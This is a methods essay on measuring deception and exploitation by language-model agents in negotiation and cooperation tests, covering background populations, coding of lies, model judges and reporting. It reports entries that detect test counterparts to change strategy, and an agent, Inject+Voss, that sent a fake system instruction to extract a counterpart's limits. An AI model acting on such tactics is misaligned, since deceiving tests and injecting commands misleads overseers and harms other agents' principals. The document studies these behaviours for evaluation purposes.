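Against the frozen population, the developer's models appear to become five times as deceptive in two years, although all three follow the same rule. The rise does not reflect a change in disposition, but the figure of 25 is still a real result that matters to anyone whose agent is two levels behind. An ageing population can also make models look safer. For instance, an old counterpart may negotiate too weakly to push a new model into breaking its own limits, so the rate of broken limits falls without any improvement in the model.

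An agent's normalized score can change even when the background population stays fixed, because it can depend on which other agents are evaluated. In Melting Pot, the worst agent in a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. If three agents earn 10, 30 and 50 points, the one with 30 scores 0.5. Adding an agent that earns 90 would lower that score to 0.25. The Concordia contest avoided this by normalizing scores with the theoretical limits of each scenario.

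Melting Pot includes a rough check on whether agents can still improve their scores on a scenario. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiter" agents on individual test scenarios to estimate the highest achievable score. Once ordinary agents match the exploiter, the scenario may no longer distinguish good agents from better ones. The estimate is unreliable when the scenario's bots are strong, because in some competitive games the exploiters learned little and did worse than agents trained in self-play.

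### Recognised, withdrawn or replaced

An agent that can tell a test counterpart from a real one may behave differently with it. Two Concordia entries tried to identify their counterparts. One, Sherlock, looked for other Sherlock agents and switched strategy depending on whether it seemed to be in resident or visitor mode. The other tried to detect its own clones so it could cooperate with them. Neither did well, finishing 23rd and 20th of 26 by Elo, respectively.

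People programmed both entries to do this, so they are not evidence that language models do it unprompted. But scripts would make it easy, because they repeat the same phrases and follow a pattern that a model can identify within a few rounds. A tester could check for it by having a language model reword the script's messages without changing its decisions. If the scored agent then behaves differently, its original score partly reflected how artificial the counterpart seemed.

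Developers can change or withdraw hosted models, which run on their servers. Concordia contestants complained that a change of evaluation model during the contest disrupted their baselines. Replacing a withdrawn counterpart with its successor can change scores sharply. Suppose a tester's only counterpart is GPT-4o Mini and its replacement is GPT-5 Mini. If both cooperate at their average rates in Affonso's data (50.3% and 6.3%), the cooperation score of an agent with Gemini 3 Flash's reciprocation and forgiveness would drop from 42% to 6%.

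Affonso warns organisations about the same upgrade but overstates its effect when he says the new model would defect 33 times as often. By his own figures, defection rises from about 50% to 94%. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

### Renewing the population

Leibo and colleagues expected Melting Pot to improve over time as researchers built new background populations from the latest agents. Updating the populations keeps the test challenging, but it makes new scores no longer comparable with older ones, because models tested in different years were tested with different counterparts.

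An overlap period can make scores comparable again after the background population changes. The tester runs several scored agents against both the old and the new population and compares the results. Suppose three agents score 10, 20 and 30 with the old population and 16, 26 and 36 with the new one. Every score rises by 6 points, so the tester can adjust for the change. If the new scores are 16, 18 and 45, no single adjustment will work, because the agents respond to the new population in different ways. The tester should then start a new series. The overlap doubles the number of runs for those agents and requires that they still be available.

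Pinning versions makes overlaps less frequent. Pinning an open-weight population means archiving the weights, prompts, settings and game code. Hosted models often have dated versions, but these last only until the developer retires them. A tester who wants a permanent population therefore can't use the strongest hosted models as counterparts, which makes ageing worse.

The best protection against misreading results from an aged population is to include counterparts at several capability levels and report each level separately. In the example above, readers would see that deception had risen only towards weaker agents. However, splitting the runs makes each estimate less precise. At a deception rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for 600 runs together, but 2.1 points per level if they are split into three levels of 200. Tripling the runs would restore the precision but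 also triple the cost. The levels also need new members from time to time, since a counterpart that was strong when the test began may belong in the middle level two years later.

Keeping some counterparts secret prevents developers from tuning their models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Smith and colleagues have released their scenarios, evaluation code and contestants' agents, which lets other researchers rerun the contest but also lets future contestants train on previously held-out material. Even without a release, counterparts become less secret as they are used. When the scored agent is a hosted model, every message a secret counterpart sends it passes through the servers of the model's developer.

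## Separating conduct from capability in a mismatched pair

A matrix or a background population can show that an agent takes 50% of the surplus when facing equally capable counterparts and 65% when facing weak ones, but not whether the extra 15 points should count against the agent. A safety tester might call them exploitation, while the agent's principal might think the agent is doing its job well.

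### Is taking more misconduct?

Researchers rarely argue this point directly, but their measures usually imply a position. Zhang and colleagues' exploitation index counts any payoff above a fair baseline, so a strong agent that gets a very good price scores as exploitative however it got that price. By contrast, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents a summary of the other side's preferences and treated the agents' failure to profit from it as a weakness.

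The argument for competent service is that an agent has a duty to get its principal a good price. A seller's agent that accepted less because the buyer was weak would be giving away its principal's money without permission. Any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum also leaves both sides better off than no sale.

The argument for treating a strong agent's gains as misconduct is that the people who lose may be unable to protect themselves. Users of the weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice their losses, and people have little reason to replace an agent that seems fine to them. If a strong agent meets thousands of weak ones, a few dollars per sale also add up to a steady transfer of money from people with cheap agents to people with expensive ones. This harm is real, but the strong agent can prevent it only by serving its own principal worse. Giving more people capable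 agents would reduce the harm without requiring that.

A middle position judges the means rather than the share. Take the bicycle whose owner would accept $60 and whose buyer would pay $100:

| How the seller gets $90 | Seller's share of the surplus | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for $90, and the buyer accepts at once | 75% | Ordinary bargaining |
| Invents a rival bidder | 75% | False statement |
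| Threatens to post fake complaints about the buyer | 75% | Threat |
| Notices that the buyer has mistaken the bicycle for a newer model, and says nothing | 75% | Use of an error |

The last row is the hardest to judge. The buyer has misunderstood the deal they are agreeing to, unlike a buyer who haggles badly but knows what they are buying. A useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the other side knew about it. Asking a high price and keeping one's own limit private pass this test, but inventing a bidder and hiding an error fail it. Threats need a separate rule because they work only when the target knows about them.

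The middle position suits a safety score best, because an agent controls its own statements but not how well its counterpart negotiates. The results should still include the share as a measure of what the weaker side loses.

### Coding conduct from transcripts

Measuring conduct requires a codebook, which lists the acts that count and the evidence for each. For a false statement, the best evidence is the agent's instructions and the record of the negotiation. If these mention no other buyer, "someone else has offered $85" is false, and the coder doesn't have to guess what the agent believed. Claims about the agent's own limit, such as "I can't go below $80", should have a separate code. Many people expect such bluffs when they haggle, and a combined count might mostly measure how much an agent haggles.

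An agent breaks a commitment when it makes a promise and later acts against it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which tested six models in 20-round group games, defines its deception rate as the share of promise-containing messages that were flagged as deceptive. This rate indicates how reliable an agent's promises are, but not how many it makes. An agent that breaks 5 of 10 promises has a rate of 50%, while one that breaks 20 of 200 has a rate of only 10%, even though it has broken four times as many. Testers should publish both the number of promises made and the number broken.

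To measure pressure, coders can sort messages by purpose. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* sorts private messages into deal offers, appeals for punishment, coalition-building and other types. In bargaining, useful categories would include threats, invented deadlines and attempts to override the other agent's instructions.

Intent is harder to code. *When Agents Lie* (2026) classifies deception as premeditated if it appears in the agent's private plan, but warns that the plan may not faithfully reflect the computation behind the behaviour. It also finds that models from different providers can interpret public announcements differently, which gives some models lasting payoff advantages. If one model treats "I will cooperate" as a promise and another treats it as a forecast, a coder who counts every such statement as a promise will record some misunderstandings as lies.

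Two coders should mark the same sample independently. Suppose each flags 50 of 1,000 messages as false, but only 20 of these are the same messages. They agree on 94% of messages, mostly because both leave the honest ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two coders agreed on 94% of messages, but two coders who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the coders need a clearer codebook.

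Testers often use a language model as the judge, because people cannot read thousands of transcripts. Even a small rate of false alarms can hide real differences when lies are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false statements and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. An agent that lies in 2% of its statements appears to lie in 4.5%, and one that lies in 4% appears to lie in 6.1%. The second agent lies twice as often but looks only a third worse. A tester who has measured the judge's errors on a sample coded by people can recover the true rates:

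true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction fails if the judge's errors differ between agents. A capable agent's lies are probably harder to spot, so a weak judge could rate the most skilled liar as the most honest. Giving the judge the agent's private instructions reduces this problem, because the judge can then check each claim against them instead of judging how plausible it sounds. Judges may also be biased towards particular models. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language-model judges favoured their own output. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) replaced model names with "the other player" before a model rated how cooperative each agent's reasoning was. Hiding names removes the most obvious clue to a model's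 identity, but a judge may still recognise its style.

A conduct score is a poor guide to who wins. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed in bidding games. Explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's deception density, a measure of how much it lied, from 0.64 to 0.78, but did not improve win rates, which stayed below 12%. A tester who looked only at wins would have missed the increase. Most of the lying did not depend on permission, since the density was already 0.64 without it.

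### When a clean record shows inability

An agent that never deceives may be unwilling or unable to do so. To find out which, testers can run the same scenario twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to deceive. These results are invented:

| Agent | Deceives under ordinary instructions | Deceives successfully when told to | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 60% | Restraint |
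| Q | 1% | 3% | Too weak to tell |
| R | 40% | 60% | A tendency to deceive |

P and Q have equally clean records, but only P's is reassuring. If Q's developer releases a more capable version, Q's 1% gives little reason to expect that version to be honest. Testers should count refusals separately, because a refusal to deceive doesn't show that an agent is unable to.

The experiment by Cosentino and colleagues shows how inability can look like generosity. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some runs, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. When only the seller had this list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. In their written reasoning, the sellers often identified the buyer's priorities early and correctly, but they then tended to offer what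 the buyer wanted without getting enough in return.

To detect this pattern, the researchers scored each new offer on how far it moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted and on how much it improved the agent's own most important terms. A seller's offer to add a warranty in exchange for a larger down payment can score well on both measures, while an offer that only adds the warranty scores just on the first.

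These sellers would do well on an exploitation index, but perhaps only because they did not know how to use their advantage. When agents had to name a concession and a demand before each offer, the final deals were no more efficient. This suggests that the sellers were unable to exploit their advantage rather than holding back, but the evidence is inconclusive because efficiency depends on both agents and the template asked for balanced trades rather than the largest possible gain.

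### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

If two agents run on the same model, differences in their behaviour must come from their prompts or from chance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, MIT's negotiation competition. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in PNAS in June 2026. Of the 278 people who took part, 197 entered prompts in the main round. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, with a setting that kept its answers fairly consistent. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, some over price alone and some over several issues.

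The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value it created with its counterpart, the impression it left on the counterpart, and the number of messages it needed. Agents with warm prompts did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. According to the announcement on GlobeNewswire (2026), an agent called The Art of the Deal had instructions to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. It struggled to claim value because its counterparts often walked away.

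Walkaways lowered scores so much partly because a price negotiation that ended without a deal counted as zero. For example, a ruthless agent that gains $30 per deal but closes 40% of negotiations averages $12 per negotiation, while a warm agent that gains $20 per deal and closes 80% averages $16. A price measure based only on completed deals would rank the ruthless agent higher.

The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants chose their own prompts and those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing prompts generally. The penalty for ruthlessness also depends on the counterpart. Every agent that walked away was GPT-4o-mini, and a weaker or more compliant model might have stayed and accepted a bad price.

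An agent can also be warm without showing restraint. An agent called Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It claimed a lot of value and still left a good impression on its counterparts. Another agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, in which one agent hides commands for another in an ordinary message. It sent a fake system instruction that asked its counterpart to list its offers, from opening to final, and falsely promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

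A coder would mark the false promise by Inject+Voss as deception whatever the negotiated price. Therapist 2.0 is harder to classify, since asking friendly questions is not lying, but pretending to care may be. A coder cannot settle such cases using counterparts' ratings, because an agent may give a good rating to someone who took most of the surplus without the agent noticing.

Prompts can change an agent's skill as well as its manner. One entry's prompt instructed the agent to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. That agent earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations, and counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings. Using the same model therefore does not hold capability fixed. To isolate disposition, a tester should keep the planning instructions the same and change only the instruction to be warm or ruthless.

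*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to separating conduct from capability by giving each model an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude in a repeated game. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated 100% of the time with other cooperative strategies and 3% of the time with aggressive ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 100% and 63%. Changing only the counterpart's attitude can therefore move a cooperation score by almost its full range.

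### Changing the model, or matching the skill

Project Deal's within-person comparison instead changed the model and kept the person and the goods the same, but it compared results rather than conduct.

Another approach is to compare a mismatched pair with a matched one. Suppose an agent makes false statements in 12% of negotiations with a weaker counterpart. If the rate is the same with an equally skilled negotiator, the first counterpart's weakness probably doesn't explain the false statements. If the rate drops to 4%, the agent may be taking advantage of weakness.

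A tester can find a matched counterpart by having several candidates buy from and sell to the same reference agents, then choosing one whose average share is close to the scored agent's. A general rating is too coarse for this, and changing a model's reasoning budget is a poor way to adjust its bargaining skill. Giving it extra information may not help either, since the informed sellers in the car negotiations did worse. The planning instructions from the MIT competition are more promising, because one model could be the strong counterpart with them and the weak counterpart without them, so the tester would not have to switch developers.

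Agents matched for skill by their shares in one game will tend to split the surplus evenly in that game, so an even split in the main test isn't evidence of fairness. The comparison should use conduct measures or a different game. If the match is based on only a few trials, some candidates will match only by luck, so the tester should confirm the match with new negotiations.

### Changing only what the agent is told

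An agent may treat a counterpart differently because it believes the counterpart is weak, even before the counterpart has acted. A tester can check for this by changing how the counterpart is described to the agent while keeping the counterpart itself the same.

Long and Teplica did this with identity. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, with 10 points each to contribute or keep in every round. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In one condition, each model learned only that it faced another AI agent. In the other, the prompt falsely named the opponent as the model itself. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when models believed they were playing themselves:

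| Model | Both told to favour the common good | Both told to be selfish | Common good, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The effect was large in the first version, and its direction depended on the models' other instructions. It mostly disappeared in the second version, which reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's identity each round, and stopped asking for reasoning before each move. Because all three changed together, it is unclear which of them weakened the effect.

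The averages also mix the effects of belief and actual play, because both models received the false name and each therefore faced an opponent that was behaving differently. Only the first round isolates belief, because neither model had yet seen a move. In the first version, every model except Llama 4 Maverick already differed by 2 to 3 points in that round, which is good evidence that belief alone changed behaviour.

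Four copies of Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies of themselves. But Sonnet 4 gave slightly less when it played GPT-4o and was falsely told that GPT-4o was a copy of Sonnet 4. A tester therefore cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount for what a model is told about the other players' identity.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, removed the counterpart and asked 28 models to play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone follows that reasoning, the best guess is 22, and repeating this step indefinitely leads to 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that a player expects better reasoning from the others.

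Each model made 50 guesses against each of three supposed opponents: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". In 21 of the 28 models, the guess depended on the opponent. The typical guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models' training data included reports that people usually guess well above zero. The other seven models were mostly older or smaller, so a description of the counterpart may affect capable agents more.

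Kim's result is the closest evidence that a model's beliefs about its counterpart's ability matter when the counterpart's actual play is the same. But his models had nobody to deceive or exploit, and human versus AI is not the same contrast as weak versus strong. None of these experiments measured how often a model lies after being told that its counterpart is a weaker system.

A design by Del Giudice and colleagues could fill this gap. In their games, 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove. When agents saw one another's family names, they grouped themselves by name, although the task did not reward this. They did so even when the researchers shuffled the names so that they no longer matched the models, but did not form such groups without labels. In tasks that required agreement, true labels lowered the success rate from 96% to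 81%.

Shuffling labels for ability would separate the effect of belief from the effect of real weakness. The next table gives invented rates of false statements per 100 messages:

| | Agent is told the counterpart is strong | Agent is told the counterpart is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart is strong | 10 | 22 |
| Counterpart is weak | 18 | 30 |

In the full table, the label adds 12 statements and the counterpart's actual play adds 8. A tester who used only accurate labels would see the combined rise from 10 to 30 and might attribute all of it to the counterpart's ability.

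An agent still forms beliefs about its counterpart when the label is left out. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models consistently judged another model to be highly similar to themselves after reading its reasoning. It also reports that giving models a similarity score for their counterpart could induce cooperation, and that the data behind the score made little or no difference. A tester should therefore not assume that agents will check whether a label is well founded.

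### A reporting template

The template below shows these measures together for one agent, A, in a bargaining test. All entries are invented. A negotiated 400 times with each tier of counterparts, half the time as buyer and half as seller.

| Item | Entry for agent A | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparts | Six archived open-weight models, two per tier from different developers, with versions and prompts published | Others can repeat the test |
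| Capability | General rating of 1450 for A; tier averages of 1250, 1350 and 1450 | How wide each gap was, but not that it caused a difference |
| What A was told | "Another agent", with no name or ability | A was not responding to a label, though it may have guessed |
| Negotiations with a false statement | Weak tier 12%, middle 7%, equal 6% | Whether A's conduct varies with its counterparts |
| The same measure in self-play | 5% | How A treats copies of itself, but not how it treats others |
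| Broken promises and threats | 3 of 250 promises; no threats in 1,200 negotiations | The threat rate in this setting is probably below 0.25% |
| When told to deceive | Deceives successfully in 70% of negotiations | Low rates under ordinary instructions are not due to inability |
| Share of the surplus | Weak tier 62%, middle 55%, equal 50% | What weaker counterparts lose, but not whether A misbehaved |
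| Deal rate | Weak tier 78%, middle 85%, equal 88% | Whether A's large shares come with more failed deals |
| Coding | Two human coders had a kappa of 0.75 on 300 transcripts; the model judge did not see names | How far to trust the conduct rates |
| Uncertainty | False statements: weak tier minus equal tier is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10 | The difference is probably real for these counterparts, but two weak models cannot represent all weak models |

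Comparing A's share of the surplus in honest negotiations with its overall share helps to separate its conduct from its skill. Suppose A took 61% in the weak-tier negotiations where it said nothing false. Its overall share of 62% would then be almost the same without the lies, and most of its advantage would come from ordinary bargaining. If the honest negotiations instead averaged 58%, including those with a false statement would raise A's overall share by 4 points. The lies might still not be the cause, because A may lie more readily to the counterparts that are easiest to beat.
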